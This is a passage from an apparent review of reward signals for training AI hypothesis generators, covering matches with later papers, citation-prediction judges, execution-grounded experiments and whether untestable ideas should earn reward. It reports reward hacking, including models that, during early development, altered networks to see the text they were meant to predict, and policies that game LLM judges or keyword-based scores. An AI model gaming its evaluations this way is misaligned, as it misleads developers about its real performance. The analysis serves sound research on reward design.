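*Continuous Knowledge Metabolism* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used later papers to grade hypotheses rather than to train a model, but its results suggest what a reward based on later papers would favour. The system reads papers on a topic in two-month batches, keeps running notes and proposes about three hypotheses per batch. An LLM judge then rates how well each hypothesis agrees with papers from after the batch, and a rating of at least 6 out of 10 for any one paper counts as a hit. The table compares three versions of the system on 50 machine learning topics. The originality scores come from a separate LLM judgment.

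| Version | Originality (1–10) | Hypotheses that hit | Topics with a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running notes | 4.20 | 5.8% | 36 of 50 |
| All papers in one prompt | 4.77 | 3.0% | 15 of 50 |
| Running notes with labels for what changed | 5.64 | 1.4% | 11 of 50 |

The more original a version's hypotheses appeared, the less often later papers took them up. Three versions are too few to show a general rule, but a developer who rewarded hits would have chosen the least original one. Tao and colleagues point out that an original hypothesis that later papers don't take up may be ahead of its field, and the hit rate can't distinguish such a hypothesis from a bad idea. In the most original version, 3.8% of the hypotheses prompted by several papers reaching similar conclusions were hits, compared with 0.8% of those prompted by a contradiction between findings. A contradiction can be a good place to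 look for a discovery, but it is harder to guess how researchers will respond to it. Tao and colleagues also warn that people who rely on such a system may crowd into areas that are already popular.

Matching one particular paper is much harder than matching any of the papers on a topic. Wen, Ma and Liang (2026), in *Priced Guidance*, measure this with a game like Twenty Questions. A model generates multiple-choice questions about an idea it isn't given and assigns a probability to each answer. A second model, which is given the idea, picks an answer, and an answer with probability $p$ adds $-\log_2 p$ bits to the total. In their illustration, the first model gives "computer vision" a probability of 0.30, which adds 1.74 bits, and it reaches the idea after three questions with a total of 7.38 bits. If the total is $K$ bits, the probability that the same model would produce a matching idea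 without help is at least $2^{-K}$, which is about 1 in 170 for 7.38 bits.

For 87 prominent deep learning papers from May to September 2026, the best single model, Claude Fable 5.1, needed a median of 69.9 bits, which guarantees a probability of only about 1 in $10^{21}$. The true probability may be far higher, and Wen and colleagues stress that a model can produce good ideas even if any particular one would take many bits to reach. But the figure helps to explain why *Debate as Reward* gives the policy the research question, which provides much of the information a model would otherwise need. A policy that also chose its own question would rarely match a given paper, so it would learn almost nothing from a binary reward.

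A policy rewarded for ideas that match later papers can also earn the reward by reciting a paper from its training data. Wen and colleagues tested whether models recognised papers by their titles and excluded the papers that seemed familiar. Tao and colleagues used older models, whose training data mostly end before the later papers appeared. It is less clear that the ICLR 2024 papers in *Debate as Reward* were absent from Qwen2.5's training data, because the model came out four months after the conference in May 2024. The team's filter works for these papers only if it used the right end date for the training data. Unseen papers also run out, since newer models will have been trained on them.

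### Predicting what other researchers will cite

A developer can base the reward on a prediction of how the research community would receive an idea, rather than tie it to one paper. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* describes a reward model trained on more than 100,000 computer science papers. Given a research goal and an idea, it predicts how highly cited the idea's paper was compared with others from the same year. A generator trained with this reward produced ideas with higher estimated impact than the original model did. The paper calls citations a "noisy but scalable proxy" for uptake.

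Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, formed 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period. They trained a model, Scientific Judge, to pick the more cited paper in each pair based on the titles and abstracts. Training raised the 30-billion-parameter version's accuracy on new pairs from 69.7% to 82.7%, counting a pair as correct only if the model picked the more cited paper whichever one came first.

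A smaller version of the judge then trained a generator, Scientific Thinker. The generator writes a group of $G$ ideas, the judge compares every pair, and an idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} s(o_i, o_j)$$

Here $s(o_i, o_j)$ is 1 if idea $o_i$ beats idea $o_j$ and 0 otherwise. In a group of four, an idea that beats two of the others earns 2/3. Every comparison has one winner, so the average reward in a group is always 1/2, however good the ideas are. If all four ideas depended on invented findings, the most attractive would still get the highest reward.

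Three other language models compared the generator's ideas from before and after training, and by majority vote they chose the later ones in 81.5% of cases. When Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a judge that had never learned from citations, the figure was still 73.0%. Most of the gain over an even split therefore didn't require the citation data, and some of it may come from the generator learning to write text that language models rate highly. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment has tested the ideas.

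Even a perfect prediction of citations wouldn't show that an idea is true. None of the replication studies described earlier found that papers that replicate are cited more. Researchers cite work because it is useful, fashionable or easy to build on, and sometimes to disagree with it. Scientific Judge was also 86.3% accurate at predicting which of two papers got more attention online, so it may have learned to recognise what becomes popular. But it has probably learned more than famous names and fashionable topics, because training improved its accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points even when both papers were linked to the same professor or were on closely matched topics.

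The judge also has to score ideas that nobody has carried out, although it was trained on published papers. A published abstract describes work that somebody did, and if the method had failed, the paper would probably not exist in that form. The generator also writes a title and an abstract, but it can put any result in the abstract.

### How ideas fared when researchers carried them out

The best evidence on how much early ratings miss comes from two connected studies. In the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one idea each for a new way of prompting language models, on topics such as bias and factual accuracy. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. It generated 4,000 candidates per topic and discarded near-duplicates, which left about 5%. A ranking procedure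 then picked the best of those. A third set contained AI ideas that one member of the study team had selected by hand.

A language model rewrote all the ideas in the same style to hide who had written them, and 79 experts then wrote 298 reviews. The reviewers rated the AI ideas as significantly more novel than the human ones. The AI ideas seemed slightly less feasible, but the study was too small to confirm this.

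In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out one idea. They chose topics they knew and were randomly assigned ideas within those topics, 24 from AI and 19 from humans. They had three months and spent an average of 103 hours each. They could change details such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. Each wrote a short paper, and 58 reviewers rated the projects without knowing where the ideas came from. The table shows the average scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, for the same ideas before and after execution.

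| Score | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on all four measures. Stricter reviewers in the second study can't explain this, because they rated both groups and the human ideas barely changed on three of the measures. After execution, the human ideas scored higher on all four, but with only 43 ideas none of these differences was significant. The study therefore shows that reviewers initially overrated the AI ideas, but it doesn't show that human ideas are better.

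The drop in novelty is odd, because running an experiment doesn't change whether someone had the idea before. Perhaps a complete paper makes it easier to see the overlap with earlier work, or perhaps reviewers give less credit for originality when a method turns out not to work. In either case, a reward based on the early novelty ratings would have favoured the AI ideas for an advantage that later disappeared. Scores before and after execution were mostly weakly correlated. The AI ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to become the less exciting projects.

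These ideas came from a model released in 2024, and newer models may have a smaller gap. According to the summary in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), Si and colleagues say the gap arises because reviewers often have to speculate before there are results. They propose training models to predict experimental outcomes and using the predictions as a reward. This would be much faster than running the experiments, but the predictor would be another judge that a policy could exploit.

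### Training on the results of experiments

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, automated the experiments. A language model turned each idea into changes to an existing program, and a cluster of graphics processors (GPUs) ran the modified program and returned a score. They built two tasks, which were to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible, and to find a better method than GRPO for training a 1.5-billion-parameter model in mathematics.

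They first used the scores to guide a search. In each round, a model received earlier ideas and their results, then combined ideas that had beaten the starting method or proposed completely different ones. Within ten rounds, accuracy on the mathematics task rose from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best result, 68.8%, in a Stanford class with the same assignment. Training time on the other task fell from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, though the human record was 2.1 minutes. The best mathematics result came from a simplified version of GRPO with carefully tuned settings, found in the second round.

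The team then used the scores as a reward to train Qwen3-30B to propose ideas, with less encouraging results. The average score rose on both tasks (from 0.253 to 0.343 in mathematics), but the best score in each round showed no clear upward trend. An idea whose code failed to run scored 0, so some of the rise may have come from code failing less often rather than from better ideas.

The ideas also became much less varied. On the speed task, 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round were versions of two simple changes, and by the end 119 of the 128 were. One change replaces a component that rescales signals inside the network with a similar one, and the other averages several saved versions of the model. Si and colleagues also found that ideas with longer reasoning more often failed to run, and the policy learned to reason less.

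A reward for average performance encourages safe ideas even if every score is accurate. In a made-up example, a safe idea always scores 0.50, while an ambitious one scores 0.70 if its code works, which happens 30% of the time, and 0 otherwise. The ambitious idea averages 0.21, so training will favour the safe one, even though the ambitious one can score higher. A novelty reward given only to ideas whose code runs and beats the starting method might counteract this. Si and colleagues suggest measures of novelty as a possible addition but didn't test any. They briefly tried penalising similar ideas, but stopped after seeing no clear improvement in the first rounds.

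Running the experiment removes most of the benefit of inventing facts, because code that depends on an invented result won't perform better. But an experiment measures only what its designers chose. During early development, models repeatedly changed their network in ways that gave it access to the text it was supposed to predict, which made it look better than it was. Si and colleagues blocked this by evaluating the network one token at a time and fixing the evaluation settings. They didn't test whether the winning ideas work on larger models or other datasets. The mathematics search picked the best of 500 ideas on the same validation questions, so a little of its advantage is probably luck.

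### Delay, cost and coverage

The table compares the signals as rewards for new ideas.

| Signal | Delay | Cost | What it covers | How a policy can exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with a later paper | None if the paper already exists, otherwise often a year or more | Low | Ideas that somebody else also pursued | Recite leaked papers, follow the crowd, confuse the judge |
| Predicted citations | None once the reward model exists | Low | Anything with a title and an abstract | Choose popular topics, promise strong results |
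| Experiment | Minutes to months in the studies above | High | Ideas that someone can build and measure | Tamper with the measurement, prefer safe changes, benefit from lucky runs |

In Tao and colleagues' study, the matching papers appeared an average of 404 days after the hypotheses. Developers can avoid this wait by training an older model on existing papers that weren't in its earlier training data. Citations take longer to arrive, so both citation projects predict them from past papers instead of counting them for the new ideas.

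Costs differ even more. Tao and colleagues' system generates about 17 hypotheses on a topic for about $3, whereas the participants in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* received about $2,700 each for carrying out one idea, not counting computing costs. Automating an experiment lowers its cost, but it can still take a lot of computing. Each idea on the speed task used eight GPUs for up to 25 minutes, so a training step with 128 ideas took up to about 430 GPU-hours. Experiments on a drug target can't run this fast, because cells and animals need time to respond.

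A proposal to target the invented gene TREG3R would get no reward for matching later papers, but neither would a proposal about a real gene that everyone overlooked. A model that predicts citations from an abstract might well give the TREG3R proposal a high score, since new cancer targets attract attention. In a laboratory, the proposal would fail as soon as someone tried to obtain an antibody against the protein.

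## Should ideas that cannot yet be checked earn any reward?

A developer who trains a hypothesis generator must decide whether to reward proposals that nobody can test before the next training step. The strict option is to give them no reward. Some researchers see even a model's hallucinations as raw material for discovery, and others would allow speculation if the model labels it and names a test. These views conflict less than they seem to, because most defences of speculation concern what scientists should do with an idea, while the case for strictness concerns what a model learns when the idea earns a reward.

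### The case for paying nothing

If an untested claim earns a reward, a model can earn it without being right. Even a small reward can lead the model to favor untestable claims if few testable hypotheses pass their tests, as in the earlier example. A strict developer therefore gives 0 to proposals that fail a check and to proposals that cannot yet be checked.

Shi, Chen and colleagues describe a related problem in *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of systems that search for evidence and write reports. When such a system trains on tasks with many steps and its only reward is a 1 or 0 at the end, a lucky success gets the same reward as one reached by good reasoning. They say this encourages hallucinated reasoning and skipped steps. This supports the worry about rewarding what nobody has examined, but the same problem arises when a strict check covers only the conclusion.

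Strict checks also reject true ideas, because the right instrument may not exist yet or an experiment may go wrong for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. King (2026) writes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that more autonomous research systems will have to recognise when an instrument is inadequate and distinguish a failed theory from a failed experiment. A reward of 0 for every proposal that doesn't pass treats a false hypothesis the same as a true one tested with an inadequate instrument or a faulty experiment.

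With GRPO, a reward of 0 discourages an idea whenever the average reward in its group is above 0. Suppose that one of four proposals passes its test and earns 1, while the other three earn 0 because one fails its test and two can't be tested. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the successful proposal has an advantage of about +1.7 and the others have about −0.6 each. Training therefore discourages the two untested ideas as much as the refuted one.

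### Hallucinations as unlikely hypotheses

Two papers from 2024 suggested uses for hallucinations. *A Survey on Large Language Model Hallucination via a Creativity Perspective* proposed letting a model hallucinate creatively, then having someone assess and refine the results. *Genesis*, which describes a project to automate research in systems biology, suggested that some hallucinations may be useful hypotheses because laboratory experiments can test them.

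*Position: Reframing Hallucination* argues that rigidly minimising departures from established knowledge suppresses the exploration that innovation needs. It separates hallucinations that are merely inconsistent with the facts from those that are factually novel. The distinction is the right one, but a reward can use it only if there is a way to tell the two apart before anyone has tested the claim.

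The most detailed proposal is a framework by Galitsky (2026), in *Crossing the Chasm from LLM Hallucinations to Invention via Abduction*. Abduction is reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it, as when someone sees wet grass and infers that it rained. In engineering, the "observation" can be a goal, and the hypothesis is a set of design features that would achieve it. The framework has four ingredients: background theory $T$, candidate features $A$, the goal $O$ and constraints $IC$, such as physical laws and safety limits. A set of features $H$ chosen from $A$ is acceptable if

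$$T \cup H \models O \quad\text{and}\quad T \cup H \cup IC \not\models \bot$$

The first condition is that the features and the theory together imply the goal. The second is that they don't contradict the constraints. To count as an invention, $H$ must also contain something that isn't part of a known standard design. A hallucination enters $A$ as a candidate with a low prior probability or a high risk of breaking a constraint, so the solver can consider it without treating it as a fact.

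In Galitsky's main example, an engineer asked a language model whether a reactor packed with solid catalyst could regulate its temperature without external control. The model answered that hot spots would migrate along the catalyst and stabilise the temperature through an "internal oscillatory catalytic feedback mechanism". Reaction engineers know of no such mechanism. The engineer treated the answer as a suggestion and asked whether variations in the catalyst could have a similar effect. The analysis ruled out the migrating hot spots but led to a different design, in which the catalyst's activity varies along the reactor and built-in conductive parts spread the heat.

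This is a plausible account of how a wrong answer can help someone think, but the formal version doesn't need the hallucination. The graded catalyst and the conductive parts were already on the list of candidate features, so the solver can find the same design even if we delete the hallucinated mechanism from the list. If the hallucination contributed anything, it led the engineer to consider that kind of design.

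The framework is also stricter than its motivation suggests. It allows only new arrangements of things engineers already understand. It eliminates the hot-spot mechanism because no accepted theory supports it, and the same rule would eliminate a real mechanism that theory doesn't yet cover.

Galitsky tested the framework on 30 questions written to provoke plausible but wrong explanations. A hallucination counted as repaired if the system found at least one hypothesis that satisfied all the constraints. The yield is the share of hallucinations that led to a feasible, non-trivial invention. The full framework also generates rival explanations, which Galitsky calls counter-abduction.

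| System | Hallucinations repaired | Yield of inventions |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | – | 0.06 |
| Constraint checking | 31% | 0.16 |
| Abduction | 46% | 0.30 |
| Full framework | 67% | 0.39 |

The full framework's yield of 0.39 is about 2.4 times the 0.16 from constraint checking alone, though Galitsky writes that it is nearly four times. With so few questions, the difference may be about seven inventions. Evaluators rated the full framework's inventions 4.2 out of 5 on average for feasibility, defined as consistency with physical and logical constraints. The evaluation did not involve building any of them.

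Every case starts from a hallucination, so the most important comparison is missing. We can't tell whether an accurate answer, or a random list of reactor parts, would have led to as many inventions. The results do suggest that abduction recovers more from a bad answer than deleting the parts that break a rule does.

### Who does the filtering?

Generating ideas first and filtering them later shifts the work to whoever filters them. Even with the full framework, about six in ten hallucinations in Galitsky's test led to no invention. Galitsky acknowledges that someone must also write down the theory and constraints, which can take a lot of work or be impossible in a poorly understood field, and that experts still have to judge the results.

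Two examples in King's survey show why unchecked ideas can be valuable and why they can be hard to check. A protein model called ESM3 generated a working fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the nearest known one, which is a strong argument for letting models propose things far from what is already known. Another system, GNoME, identified 2.2 million candidate crystal structures, and calculations placed 381,000 of them among the most stable. A laboratory that made and tested ten of those a day would need more than a century to finish. A chatbot can produce hypotheses at least as easily as either of these systems, usually without a calculation that narrows them down.

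*Advancing the Scientific Method with Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that a language model could filter hallucinated hypotheses and recommend which to test. That would save time, but it again relies on a judge whose errors a policy can learn to exploit. According to *LLM4SR* (2025), a survey of language models in research, even an expert's evaluation of a new hypothesis is not reliable enough in some fields, such as chemistry.

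A more elaborate filter may not help much. In *Hallucination as a Feature, not a Defect*, Rodríguez Álvarez (2026) built a system in which one model speculates and another uses web search to criticise its ideas, for eight rounds. The study compared this system with five simpler arrangements in 180 runs on two problems, desalinating water and resolving parliamentary deadlock. Asking a model directly for ideas was among the weakest methods. Letting a model revise its own ideas produced the highest rate of hypotheses that the study counted as both valid and highly novel. It also used far fewer model calls than the full system.

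The study is exploratory, and its 180 runs cover only two problems. It gives no reason to think that more speculation followed by more criticism is generally better. However, Rodríguez Álvarez argues from examples that the full system helps where physical or legal limits rule out attractive ideas.

### Speculation with a test attached

King's survey describes a division of labour that lets a system consider speculative hypotheses without accepting them as true. A neural network may propose a hypothesis, but other components check its logic, compare it with alternatives and choose an experiment that would distinguish between them. A robot runs the experiment, and the system revises its beliefs.

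An early robot scientist called Adam worked this way in yeast genetics. It stored competing hypotheses in formal logic, each with a probability, and ran experiments to decide between them. A hypothesis could be stored without counting as knowledge. But Adam's domain was narrow and highly structured, which made it much easier to say what each hypothesis predicted.

Shi and colleagues suggest treating two kinds of novelty differently. Generative novelty is a new combination or perspective, while deductive novelty is a conclusion that follows logically from known facts. The distinction is useful for a reward because a program or an expert can check a deduction without waiting for an experiment. But a valid deduction can start from a false premise. For example, if every receptor on regulatory T cells restrains the immune system and TREG3R is such a receptor, it follows that TREG3R restrains the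 immune system, even though no gene called TREG3R exists.

Many scientific ideas also fall between the two kinds. King recalls that in 1986 Don Swanson connected research on fish oil and blood viscosity with separate research on Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of blood flow to the fingers and toes. No publication had linked fish oil to the syndrome directly. Each step had support in the literature, but it didn't follow that fish oil would help patients. Under a reward for strict deductions, the idea would have scored zero, although it was specific and a clinical trial could test it.

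For ideas that don't follow from known facts, Shi and colleagues recommend registering testable claims in advance, with a plan for verifying them. They also suggest removing sources one at a time to see which ones a conclusion depends on. If a model reaches the same conclusion without the paper it cites as the basis, it probably didn't rely on that paper. They further suggest feeding the system false information and counting how often it produces an original-looking but wrong result. For example, a developer could insert a fake abstract about TREG3R. Shi and colleagues propose these methods for evaluating systems, and a policy trained against them might find ways around them.

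A required test is the easiest part to fake, because a model can fill in a template, and the template may require little. In Rodríguez Álvarez's study, a hypothesis gets a quarter of a point each for having a domain, a mechanism, a measurable variable and a way to test it, and it counts as specific if it reaches 0.75. The domain comes from the problem, so every hypothesis gets that quarter point. If the output has no explicit field for one of the other three, a program looks for words such as "effect", "pressure" and "experiment".

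The sentence "TREG3R has an effect on tumour pressure that an experiment could measure" would apparently get full marks for specificity. A hypothesis with a mechanism and a measurable variable would also pass without being tested. To count as valid in the study, a hypothesis must meet other conditions too, including a feasibility rating from a language model, and Rodríguez Álvarez does not present the result as scientific validation. But a model trained with this score as its reward would learn which words to use.

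A test is useful only if its result could count against the hypothesis. The model should therefore state which result it expects, which result would refute the idea and what a rival explanation predicts. "Measure the tumours after treatment" does none of this. "Blocking the receptor will shrink tumours in mice that have it and make no difference in mice that lack it" at least makes a prediction that an experiment could contradict. But a model can write a good test for a bad idea, so a good test makes the hypothesis worth testing but is little evidence that it is true.

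### Can a model say how speculative its idea is?

A label such as "speculative" helps a reader decide how much to trust a claim, but a laboratory choosing among a thousand such claims needs to know which are more likely to be true. The model's stated confidence could help if it is calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the claims it rates 20% likely turn out to be true.

A model's confidence may be an unreliable measure. King notes that neural networks don't naturally provide calibrated probabilities, and *Advancing the Scientific Method with Large Language Models* says that confidence measures for research agents are mostly limited to success rates, particularly on open-ended tasks. A model's stated confidence can also be inconsistent with its choices, as Sonnet's was in Yang and Shi's experiment.

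Training can reward honest confidence if someone eventually learns whether the claim is true. The Brier score, a standard method, penalises a stated probability $c$ by $(c-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false. For a claim with a 10% chance of being true, the expected penalty is 0.09 for stating 0.1 and 0.73 for stating 0.9. The model does best by stating its actual estimate.

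This solves only part of the problem. A model can avoid any penalty by proposing absurdities with a probability of 0 or repeating textbook facts with a probability of 1. The score rewards knowing how likely a claim is, so the developer needs another way to favor interesting claims. The score also can't be calculated without a test result to supply $y$. A model will learn to label everything "speculative" if the label alone exempts a claim from checking, and to omit the label if using it lowers the reward.

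### Keeping an idea without reinforcing it

When a scientist reads an unverified idea and finds it useless, they usually lose some time, but the model doesn't change. When the same idea earns a reward in training, the model becomes more likely to produce others like it, including in answers to people who can't check them. Galitsky's reactor engineer could benefit from a hallucination without anyone training the model to hallucinate more, so the example doesn't support rewarding hallucination. The case for not rewarding an unverified idea is also not a reason to delete it.

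A developer can act on this difference by leaving untestable proposals out of the training update. In the earlier group of four, only the successful and the failed proposal would then count, with advantages of +1 and −1. The two untested ideas would have no direct effect on training. This avoids punishing untestable proposals, but they may still become more common. When training makes failed proposals less likely, the lost probability shifts to other outputs, which may include claims that nobody can test. The developer would have to watch for an increase in such claims.

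If a test is possible but expensive, the developer can run it on a random sample of proposals and train only on the results. The sample has to be random because a policy could learn to evade any other selection rule. With 128 proposals per step and a 5% sample, a laboratory would run about six tests per step. If one novel hypothesis in twenty is true, a test would confirm one only about once every three steps, even if the tests made no mistakes. That is a weak training signal, and for cancer drugs each step could take months.

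Some ideas can't be tested with present tools. A developer can still store them for scientists to read, along with the model's reasons and the observation that would refute each one. For example, a proposal about a real but little-studied gene could stay stored until someone develops an antibody against the gene's protein, and the model would not be trained on it in the meantime.
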